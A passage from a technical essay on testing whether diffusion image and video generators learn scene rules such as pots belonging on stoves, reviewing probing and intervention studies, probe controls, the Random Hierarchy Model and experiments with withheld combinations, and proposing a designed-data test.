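Removing these units deleted most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects that define a scene are less optional in a GAN's output. If so, the effect would be a sign of diagnosticity. But common objects may involve more units, so that removing 20 leaves enough to draw a table.

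### A violation test inside the generator

Bau and colleagues also switched on the 20 door units at single locations in church scenes. Switching them on at a spot on a building, particularly near a window or bricks, could produce a door whose size, orientation and style matched the building. Switching them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

This is a violation test inside the generator. A door in the sky is a syntactic violation because doors belong in church scenes, but not in the sky. The test makes the same intervention at every location, with no prompt specifying where the door should go, and records whether a door appears.

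Bau and colleagues also traced the change through later layers. It grew until layer 12 of 14, and its effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the network's response to the door units depends on the surrounding scene, but they did not determine how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

Association could still explain the failure in the sky, where doors are rare. Typical position explains the failure on trees less well, because trees and buildings can be at the same height. However, the researchers didn't match the locations for height. The intervention left the other 492 units at each location unchanged. In the sky, those units still represented sky, and they may have outweighed the door units even if the network had learned no rule about doors.

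Another problem is that the researchers selected the units for their effect at locations that already had a door or where the network could be made to draw one. Other units might have worked better in the sky. A useful control would be to switch on the same number of units for something that does appear against the sky, such as a spire. A tester could also check for a relation between door and building by removing the building units around a location where inserting a door had worked, then seeing whether the door still appears at that height.

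### Layout in the first steps of denoising

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for simple scene geometry in Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures in 15 denoising steps and trained linear probes on the activations at each step. One probe predicted which parts of the final picture would belong to the foreground object, and another predicted the relative depth of each point. They obtained the labels for both probes by running two existing vision networks on the finished pictures.

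The foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and actual objects, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is perfect. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Foreground score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
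| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained diffusion network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

By step 5 the foreground probe had almost reached its peak accuracy, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, the vision network that supplied the depth labels couldn't recover the layout from the unfinished picture until step 11. The autoencoder that compresses the pictures had little of this information at step 5, so the diffusion network must have computed much of the layout itself.

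Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. In pictures 512 pixels wide, they shifted the foreground outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Using the same prompt and starting noise, they adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted outline, then let the network finish the picture. They tried five different shifts for each of 371 pictures.

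The new foreground object had a median overlap of 0.69 with the requested outline, compared with 0.46 for the original object. A similar intervention on depth, in the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The requested shifts were random, so general damage to the picture is unlikely to explain why objects moved in the requested direction. Changing the activations later in the process had little effect on the object's position.

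These experiments show that Stable Diffusion represents where the foreground is and uses that representation to draw the picture, but not that it represents what the foreground object is or what should be near it. The researchers kept only 617 of their original 1,000 pictures after removing unsuitable ones, including those without a clear foreground object, and many kitchens have no such object either. The method could still be adapted for a moved-anchor test by training a probe to locate the stove, shifting the stove in the first few steps, and seeing whether the pot moves too.

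### Position signals

A network can also represent position independently of any object. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, trained linear probes on activations from single locations in three Stable Diffusion models, using 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes. The probes predicted each location's row and column from its activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on the middle layers, where the maps are coarsest, were right more than 90% of the time on new photographs. Coarse maps make the task easier because they have fewer rows and columns, but the middle layers still did better when the researchers made the task equally coarse for the other layers.

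This position signal could produce a syntactic effect even if the network encodes no relation between objects. Suppose some activations indicate a pot and others indicate the bottom row. A later layer that had learned how rarely the two go together would respond to a pot on the floor whether or not the scene contained a stove. The network would then contain the typical-position baseline described earlier. Loos and Linhardt didn't intervene on the position signal, so its role in generating images is unknown.

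A position signal can even produce the right relation between objects. In the model with random word codes, Wang and colleagues found a component that turned the word "above" into a gradient that was strongest at the top of the canvas and marked where to draw the first shape. The component was active from the first denoising step, before either shape existed, so it couldn't have been locating one shape relative to the other. When they blocked its access to the relation words, the proportion of correct relations fell from 67% to 33%. A larger generator might put a pot above a stove in the same way, by placing the pot towards the top of the image and the stove towards the bottom.

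Loos and Linhardt also found two kinds of anomaly that could mislead a tester. Activations from the corners of a picture were unusually similar to one another, whatever the corners showed. And in about a quarter of the pictures they analysed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, small patches had abnormally large activations that didn't seem to reflect only the local content. If such a patch falls on a misplaced pot, it can look like a response to the violation. These patches appear in different places in different pictures and at different noise levels, so averaging over many pairs and several noise levels should reduce their effect. Keeping the pot away from the corners should help with the first anomaly.

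### Internal responses that don't change the picture

A network may respond to something internally without any visible effect on its output. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied this with colour illusions, in which two identical patches look different because of their surroundings. They ran 35 such pictures through diffusion models and compared the activations at the two patches.

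In a model trained on churches, the difference was clearest in the middle of the network, at 0.66 standard deviations. Setting 140 illusion-sensitive units to zero in one layer reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of 140 units. The 43.8% figure is inflated because the researchers chose the units using the same 35 pictures they tested them on. When they left out the tested picture while choosing the units, the median reduction was 21.8%.

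They then copied activations from the illusion pictures into the processing of versions without the illusion. If the network used these activations to draw, the two patches should have differed in shade. The shift in shade was about zero in all four models tested. Ranka and Chopra call such representations "perceptual phantoms".

The evidence for phantoms is weaker than the name suggests. As a check on the method, the researchers also added a large brightness signal to one patch's activations, and that didn't change the picture either. The method may therefore be unable to transmit any change to the picture, whether or not the change relates to an illusion. Many tests also started from pictures with little added noise, when most of the picture is already fixed. The researchers got the same result with almost pure noise, but after only one denoising step. Chen and colleagues did change the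 picture when they altered several early steps.

Ranka and Chopra have better evidence from a different test, in which they removed units from a middle layer of the network and measured how much the reconstructed picture changed. At the two noise levels they mainly used, removing the illusion-sensitive units changed the picture 9% to 14% less than removing random units. But in the layer just before, removing the illusion-sensitive units changed it more than removing random ones. This suggests only that the illusion-sensitive units have less influence on the output at one stage of processing.

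A generator could respond internally to a pot on the floor and still draw it there, so its pictures alone can't rule out such a response. The denoising loss can't rule it out either, because the loss depends only on the network's final prediction. But an internal response that never affects the output can't explain why the generator usually puts pots on stoves.

### Controls for a probe

**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights still passes on some information about brightness, size and position. If a probe does as well on its activations as on the trained network's, training didn't produce the result. This comparison should use several untrained networks because results can vary between them. In Ranka and Chopra's study, a trained diffusion transformer had a peak illusion effect of 0.71. Four of five untrained versions had effects between 0.10 and 0.42, but the fifth reached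 0.74.

**Control tasks.** A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a language network. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task* in which each word had a random label that a probe could only memorise.

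| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*. The large probe was no better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the network.

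A selective probe for misplaced pots could still be reading the pot's height. For scenes, then, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in language models by shuffling the correct labels only among activations from the same position. For scenes, a tester could divide the picture into a grid and shuffle the labels "well placed" and "misplaced" among pots in the same square. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which squares usually contain well-placed pots. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, it is using more than the pot's square.

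The tester can hold out a scene type, for example by training the probe on kitchens and bathrooms and testing it on offices. If the probe fails on offices, it may have learned only isolated facts about pots and soap. All pictures of the same room should go in the same set, whether training or test, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising the room.

The tester should choose the noise level and layer using pictures that are not in the final test, as with the noise level for the denoising loss. Ranka and Chopra had 246 combinations of noise level and layer to choose from in their main model.

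### A probe for an object and its anchor

The closest published probe concerns physical support. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, marked pairs of regions in photographs of rooms, such as a sheet of paper and a table. For each region they averaged Stable Diffusion's activations into a list of numbers, v. A linear probe then used the difference between the two lists to predict whether region A rests on region B:

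score(A, B) = w · (v_A − v_B) + b

On new photographs, the area under the curve was 0.921. The main comparison is with four other trained networks, which scored between 0.841 and 0.928, rather than with an untrained network or a probe given only the regions' positions. Position could account for much of the result, because an object is usually higher in the picture than whatever supports it, and Loos and Linhardt showed that Stable Diffusion's activations contain information about height.

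The formula also limits what the probe can detect. It gives each region a single number, w · v, and compares the two numbers. If an object's activations were the same in every setting, then

score(pot, stove) + score(soap, washbasin) = score(pot, washbasin) + score(soap, stove)

The probe therefore couldn't score both proper pairs above both improper ones. In a real network, the pot's activations also carry traces of its surroundings, so the equation is only approximate. But a probe for anchors should be able to detect specific pairings directly. One that can is

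score(A, B) = v_Aᵀ W v_B + b

where W is a grid of weights with one entry for each combination of a number from A and a number from B. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) uses a probe of this form to predict whether two patches of a picture belong to the same object. In that probe, swapping the patches makes no difference. An anchor probe has to drop this restriction, since a pot on a stove is not the same as a stove on a pot. W also needs a limit on its complexity, because it has many more weights than w and can memorise more.

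The probe's task is to detect when an object is on its own anchor:

| Picture | Do they belong together? | Is the object on the anchor? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pot on the stove | yes | yes | yes |
| Pot on the floor by the stove | yes | no | no |
| Soap on the stove | no | yes | no |
| Soap on the floor by the stove | no | no | no |

A probe that detects only co-occurrence will wrongly accept the pot on the floor, and one that detects only support will wrongly accept the soap on the stove. The tester repeats the four pictures with a washbasin in place of the stove, which reverses the correct answers for the pot and the soap.

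Rendered scenes are best for this because the tester can keep the pot in the same part of the frame and move the stove top instead. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), which uses a similar probe, warns that size, distance and type of object are related in natural pictures and can be mistaken for one another. The tester should therefore train another probe on only the sizes and positions of the two regions. The anchor probe has to outperform this one as well as the shuffled and untrained controls.

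Even then, the network may represent "these belong together" and "this is on that" separately, with only the probe combining them. To test whether the network itself uses the combination, the tester can intervene while the model is generating a kitchen. The tester shifts the representation of the stove during the first few steps, leaves the pot's activations alone and checks where the pot appears in the finished picture. If the stove doesn't move, the intervention has failed and the pot's position isn't evidence either way. If the pot follows the stove, the tester can repeat the intervention with the controls from the earlier moved-anchor test, the nearby fridge and the unfamiliar pan.

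## Training models on data whose rules are known

If a web-trained generator puts a newly designed pan on a stove, nobody can rule out that its training pictures included something very similar. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* that standard benchmark scores can't separate generalisation from the retrieval of familiar patterns.

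The alternative is to train a model from scratch on data that the tester designs. The tester chooses which combinations to include and which to withhold, then checks the output one rule at a time. The association baselines also become exact, because the tester knows how often everything appeared and doesn't have to estimate it from someone else's labelled photographs.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

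The simplest data of this kind are strings of letters. The *Random Hierarchy Model* is an artificial language in which symbols expand into smaller symbols over several levels, much as a room divides into phrases and phrases into objects. It has four parameters: the number of levels (L), symbols at each level (v), rules for each symbol (m), and smaller symbols that each rule produces (s).

Here is a small version with L = 2, v = 3, m = 2 and s = 2:

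| Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|
| X becomes PQ or QR | P becomes ab or ca |
| Y becomes QP or RR | Q becomes bb or ac |
| Z becomes PP or RQ | R becomes ba or cc |

To make a string, a computer picks X, Y or Z at random, say X. It then picks one of the two rules for X, say PQ. It expands P into ca and Q into bb, which gives the string cabb. The model in training gets only these four letters and has to infer the symbols and rules that produced them.

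A string can break the rules at either level. In cabc, the second pair is bc, which no symbol produces. In bbac, both pairs are legal, but both come from Q, and no upper symbol produces QQ. A model that had learned only the legal pairs would accept bbac. The scene equivalent of bbac would be a room where every small object is on its proper anchor but the anchors don't belong together.

Violations are possible here because the rules use only six of the nine possible pairs at each level. If the rules use every pair, the hierarchy doesn't constrain the visible strings at all, as *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) notes. This is easy to overlook. The small grammar that Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, use as an illustration has three symbols with three rules each, so it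 uses all nine pairs and every string is legal. (Their experiments use a different grammar, which does rule some strings out.)

The number of legal strings is

N = v · m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)), where d = s^L is the length of a string

The small version has 3 · 2³ = 24 legal strings, out of 81 possible strings of four letters. With v = 6, m = 4, L = 4 and s = 2, each string has 16 letters and takes 15 choices among four rules, so there are 6 · 4¹⁵ legal strings, or about 6.4 billion.

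### Which rules a model learns first

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on such strings in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. Adding noise to a string means replacing some of its letters with random ones, and the model learns to predict the originals. They trained models on sets of various sizes, generated 1,024 strings with each, and checked how many obeyed the rules at each level.

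The models learned the lowest rules first. With a moderate number of examples, they produced strings in which neighbouring letters fitted together but the whole did not. To learn the rules at level l, a model needed a number of examples that grew roughly as

P_l ~ v · m^(l+1)

The lowest level is a special case, since a model can simply memorise its v · m legal pairs. For the grammar with 6.4 billion strings, this gives:

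| What the model learns | Examples needed, omitting constants |
|---|---|
| Legal pairs of letters | 24 |
| Rules up to level 2 | 384 |
| Rules up to level 3 | 1,536 |
| Rules up to level 4 | 6,144 |

About 6,000 examples, roughly one in a million of the legal strings, could be enough to learn all the rules. The formula behind this estimate omits constant factors, so the true number might be several times larger or smaller. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained models on 20,000 strings from a grammar of this size, and the models could then generate new legal strings.

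A model can generate legal strings by copying its training data, so legal strings alone don't show that it has learned the rules. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025), the formula gave a threshold of 4,096 examples for a smaller grammar. A model trained on 256 examples produced legal strings only after it started reproducing its training data. With 16,384 examples, more than 85% of the strings were legal before any copying began.

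### How counts turn into rules

In the small grammar, ab and ca both come from P, so they appear in the same contexts. At the start of a string, either can be followed by ab, ca, bb or ac, but never by ba or cc. A learner that detects this can group ab and ca together. If it has seen abbb but never cabb, it can still generate cabb. Word2vec, which Favero and colleagues use as a comparison, similarly groups words by their neighbours. Once the learner has formed the lowest groups, it can group combinations of them, and so on up the hierarchy.

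Each higher level takes more examples to learn because the correlations that reveal it are weaker. The correlation between a letter and a combination of symbols further up is typically about 1/√(v³m^(l+2)). In a sample of P strings, chance produces correlations of about 1/√(v²mP). The two are equal when P = v · m^(l+1), which is the formula above. With fewer examples, the learner can't tell the real correlation from noise.

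Two results suggest that diffusion models learn in this way. The number of examples the diffusion model needed grew at the same rate as the number needed by a simple clustering algorithm that used only these correlations. And as the training set grew, the network's internal activations changed less when the researchers swapped one expansion of a symbol for another. But the researchers had built the network to match the grammar, with each layer combining s neighbouring symbols, so the hierarchy may be harder for other networks to learn.

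Favero and colleagues looked for the same order in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model's pictures first showed textures, then parts of objects, and finally coherent scenes. This fits the theory, although there is no list of rules for photographs to check the results against.

### Structure learned from statistics

These models were trained only on examples and apparently learned from how often things appeared together. They still learned groups and rules that covered billions of unseen strings, so structure and statistics can both explain a model's behaviour. When a model responds to a pot on the floor, it is more useful to ask which statistics it has captured and how far they generalise than to choose between the two. Groups learned from counts of pans and stoves can extend to new combinations, whereas separate counts for each pan and stove don't.

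A defender of the association account can accept all of this and still object that the model has seen every part of a new string in a similar position, so only the combination is new. The grammar also makes it unusually safe to treat items as a group, because any expansion of P can replace any other. Real objects are less interchangeable. A kettle and a frying pan both go on a stove, for example, but only the pan can go in an oven. On this view, the results show that the models can fill in gaps between familiar cases, which is less than most people mean by knowing where things go.

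Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, provide some support for the objection. They trained models on separate sets of 1,024 photographs of faces and had them generate pictures from the same noise. At first, the pictures from different models became more alike. Later, while error on new faces was still falling, the pictures diverged, and some came to resemble faces in their own model's training set. The same thing happened with data from a hierarchical grammar, as the models were starting to learn finer details. So a model can get better at predicting new examples while relying more on particular training examples.

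I think the objection is right about ordinary held-out examples, which are too similar to the training data to settle much.

But the simpler version of the association account still fails, because a model that only counts whole combinations can't produce legal combinations that never occurred in its training data. Researchers still disagree about how far a model can generalize beyond its examples, and designed data can measure that.

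### Withheld combinations

A model can fail to draw a combination because it was rare in the training data or absent from it. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using rendered scenes of simple objects. The models had to give a sphere and a cube the right colours, place one sphere in a given direction from another, or draw a given number of spheres, from one to ten.

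To study rarity, the researchers made some colours, directions or numbers much more common than others. This had surprisingly little effect, and accuracy for colours and directions stayed above 90% even with very unbalanced data. Counting accuracy varied with the size of the training set. Models trained on 2,000 pictures counted almost perfectly by memorising them, models trained on 10,000 did badly, and accuracy recovered at 100,000. The imbalance affected accuracy less than the number of objects in the scene did.

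To study the effect of combinations missing from training, the researchers arranged the combinations in a ten-by-ten grid, for example with colours as rows and directions as columns, and withheld diagonals. Each diagonal removes one cell from every row and column, so every colour and every direction still appears equally often in the training data. Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as the researchers removed more diagonals. It fell least for colours and most for directions. When a model got a colour or number wrong, it was usually close, such as seven spheres instead of eight, but wrong directions showed no clear pattern.

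In a version with ten kinds of everyday object, the models had to draw pairs that had never appeared together in training. They often drew only one of the two objects, even though any pair was acceptable in these data. In a scene experiment, a model that can't draw soap on a stove may therefore just be unable to draw an unseen pair, rather than have learned that soap doesn't belong there.

The variety of combinations seems to matter more than the number of pictures. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on scenes in which four of eight kinds of object fall and collide. When training covered six combinations, people judged 67% of the models' videos of new combinations physically abnormal. When it covered 60, they judged 10% abnormal. The six combinations included every pair of object kinds, so seeing all the pairs was not enough.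 The larger set also had ten times as many videos, but Sethi and colleagues varied the number of combinations and the number of pictures separately, and found that more combinations with few pictures each worked better than fewer combinations with many.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found that models trained to predict continuous values, as diffusion models are, recombined features much better than models trained to choose from a fixed list of image codes. Recombination typically failed if the training descriptions left out each feature 10% of the time, and web captions leave out far more than that.

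### Outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained video models on a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding and a ball falling in an arc. For constant motion, the largest model's error in speed was 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, close to the 0.010 that their measuring tool produced on real simulations. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reduced it.

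The errors suggested that the models were imitating similar training cases. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. When the cues conflicted, the models relied most on colour, followed by size, speed and shape.

Later work suggests that imitating the nearest training example doesn't fully explain how models generalise. Sethi and colleagues trained image models to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models could draw circles with radii of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. At all but one of the sizes outside the training range, they were more accurate than a predictor that always draws the nearest training size. For rotated arrows, four of ten training runs with the same setup generalised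 to all the angles missing from the training data, while three made large errors near the missing angle furthest from that data. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a type of model can learn.

Training can also improve a model's performance on conditions outside its training data. In *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), a video generator fine-tuned on simulated motion did much worse on ramps steeper and throws faster than those in its training data. A version further trained with rewards for obeying Newton's laws did better on these cases, although the extra training didn't include them.

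Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, found a different kind of failure in existing video generators. They requested specific values for properties such as gravity or bounciness, then measured the values in the resulting videos. In two of the three generators, when the motion was clear enough to measure, the measured value depended on the random seed and hardly at all on the request. It was neither the nearest familiar value nor a single default. Averaging over seeds would have hidden this, so a tester should also look at the results for each seed. But the scenes were very plain and probably unlike most of the generators' training videos.

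### A version for scene grammar

None of these experiments tests scene grammar directly, but a tester could combine their methods. The tester could invent shapes for eight small objects and eight pieces of furniture, then divide each set at random into two groups of four. The object groups can be called cookware and toiletries, and the furniture groups cookers and washbasins. Their shapes and colours would not reveal the groups, so a model could learn them only from where things go.

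Every rendered room contains one cooker, one washbasin, one piece of cookware and one toiletry. The furniture varies in height and location, so that position in the frame gives little away. The rules have three levels:

| Level | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Small objects rest on furniture | The pot floats above the stove |
| Object and anchor | Cookware goes on cookers, toiletries on washbasins | The pot is on the washbasin |
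| Room | Two of the cookers appear only with two of the washbasins, and the other two only with the other two | The stove is in a room with the wrong washbasin |

The tester trains models on datasets of different sizes and records the size at which each kind of violation starts to raise the denoising loss. If models learn these rules in the same order as in the Random Hierarchy Model, they should learn the room rule last. A list of the furniture is enough to detect a violation of that rule, without any spatial information.

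The more important test uses withheld pairs. There are 16 ways to put cookware on a cooker, and the tester withholds one diagonal of four, including the pot on the stove. The pot still appears on the other three cookers. The tester does the same for toiletries, withholding the soap on the washbasin. Two pictures then contain the same four things:

- Picture A has the pot on the stove and the soap on the washbasin.
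- Picture B has the pot on the washbasin and the soap on the stove.

The model has never seen any of these four placements, so it can't prefer either picture based on how often each object appeared on each piece of furniture. A model that has learned the groups should have a lower loss for picture A.

Picture A might also be easier to predict for some unrelated reason, like the simple videos that complicated Yuan and colleagues' results. Designed data offer an unusually good solution. The tester trains a second model in a world with the opposite rule, where cookware goes on washbasins and toiletries on cookers, and withholds the corresponding pairs. For this model, picture B is the proper one. The effect of the rule is

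[L₁(B) − L₁(A)] + [L₂(A) − L₂(B)]

where L₁ and L₂ are the two models' losses. Suppose picture B has a loss 0.004 higher than picture A in the first model and 0.001 higher in the second. The second model seems to have learned the wrong rule, but the sum is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003, so the rules did make a difference. Picture B is just harder to predict in both worlds. The tester should repeat this with several random seeds and groupings.

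A last set of pictures puts the furniture at heights outside the training range. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Placements seen in training | Withheld placements | Withheld placements at new heights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The model hasn't learned the rule, or the measure is too coarse |
| Effect | No effect | No effect | It has stored separate facts about pairs |
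| Effect | Effect | No effect | It has learned groups, but they work only in familiar layouts |
| Effect | Effect | Effect | It has learned a relation that extends beyond its examples |

The second row favours the association account, and the last favours general structure. The two sides would describe the third row differently. A clustering algorithm like the one Favero and colleagues used could also pass the test with withheld pairs, so the tester should run one as an extra baseline.

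Sethi and colleagues found that requesting a position outside the training range could also spoil an object's size, rotation and shape. A test at new heights therefore needs a control that checks whether the model can predict the stove without the pot at those heights. If it can't, its failure with the pot doesn't show whether it learned the rule.

The point at which training stops also matters. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made some rules more common than others and found that models beginning to memorise overproduced the common patterns and neglected the rare ones. A model at that stage could respond to an unusual but valid placement as if it were a violation.

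### From small models to large ones

An experiment like this can show what a kind of model is able to learn from a given set of examples, but not what a particular web-trained generator has learned. Real kitchens are less regular than any of these data sets, since pots also end up in sinks and dishwashers. Nobody knows what v and m would be for a kitchen either, so the formula can't give the number of photographs a generator needs.

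Failures in small models don't reliably transfer to large generators either. Jeong and colleagues' main models had about 90 million parameters and were trained on at most 100,000 pictures. Lei and colleagues' results with rare pairs suggest that large generators can draw many combinations that such models could not. The large generators may generalise better, or their training data may have included more of the combinations.

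As a compromise, a tester can fine-tune an open web-trained generator on the invented objects, with some placements withheld, and run the same test. The objects are new to the model, but it can still use what it has already learned about rooms. The tester has to check that the extra training hasn't damaged other abilities. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned pictures, it got better at spatial relations and worse at counting, even though its training loss fell for both.
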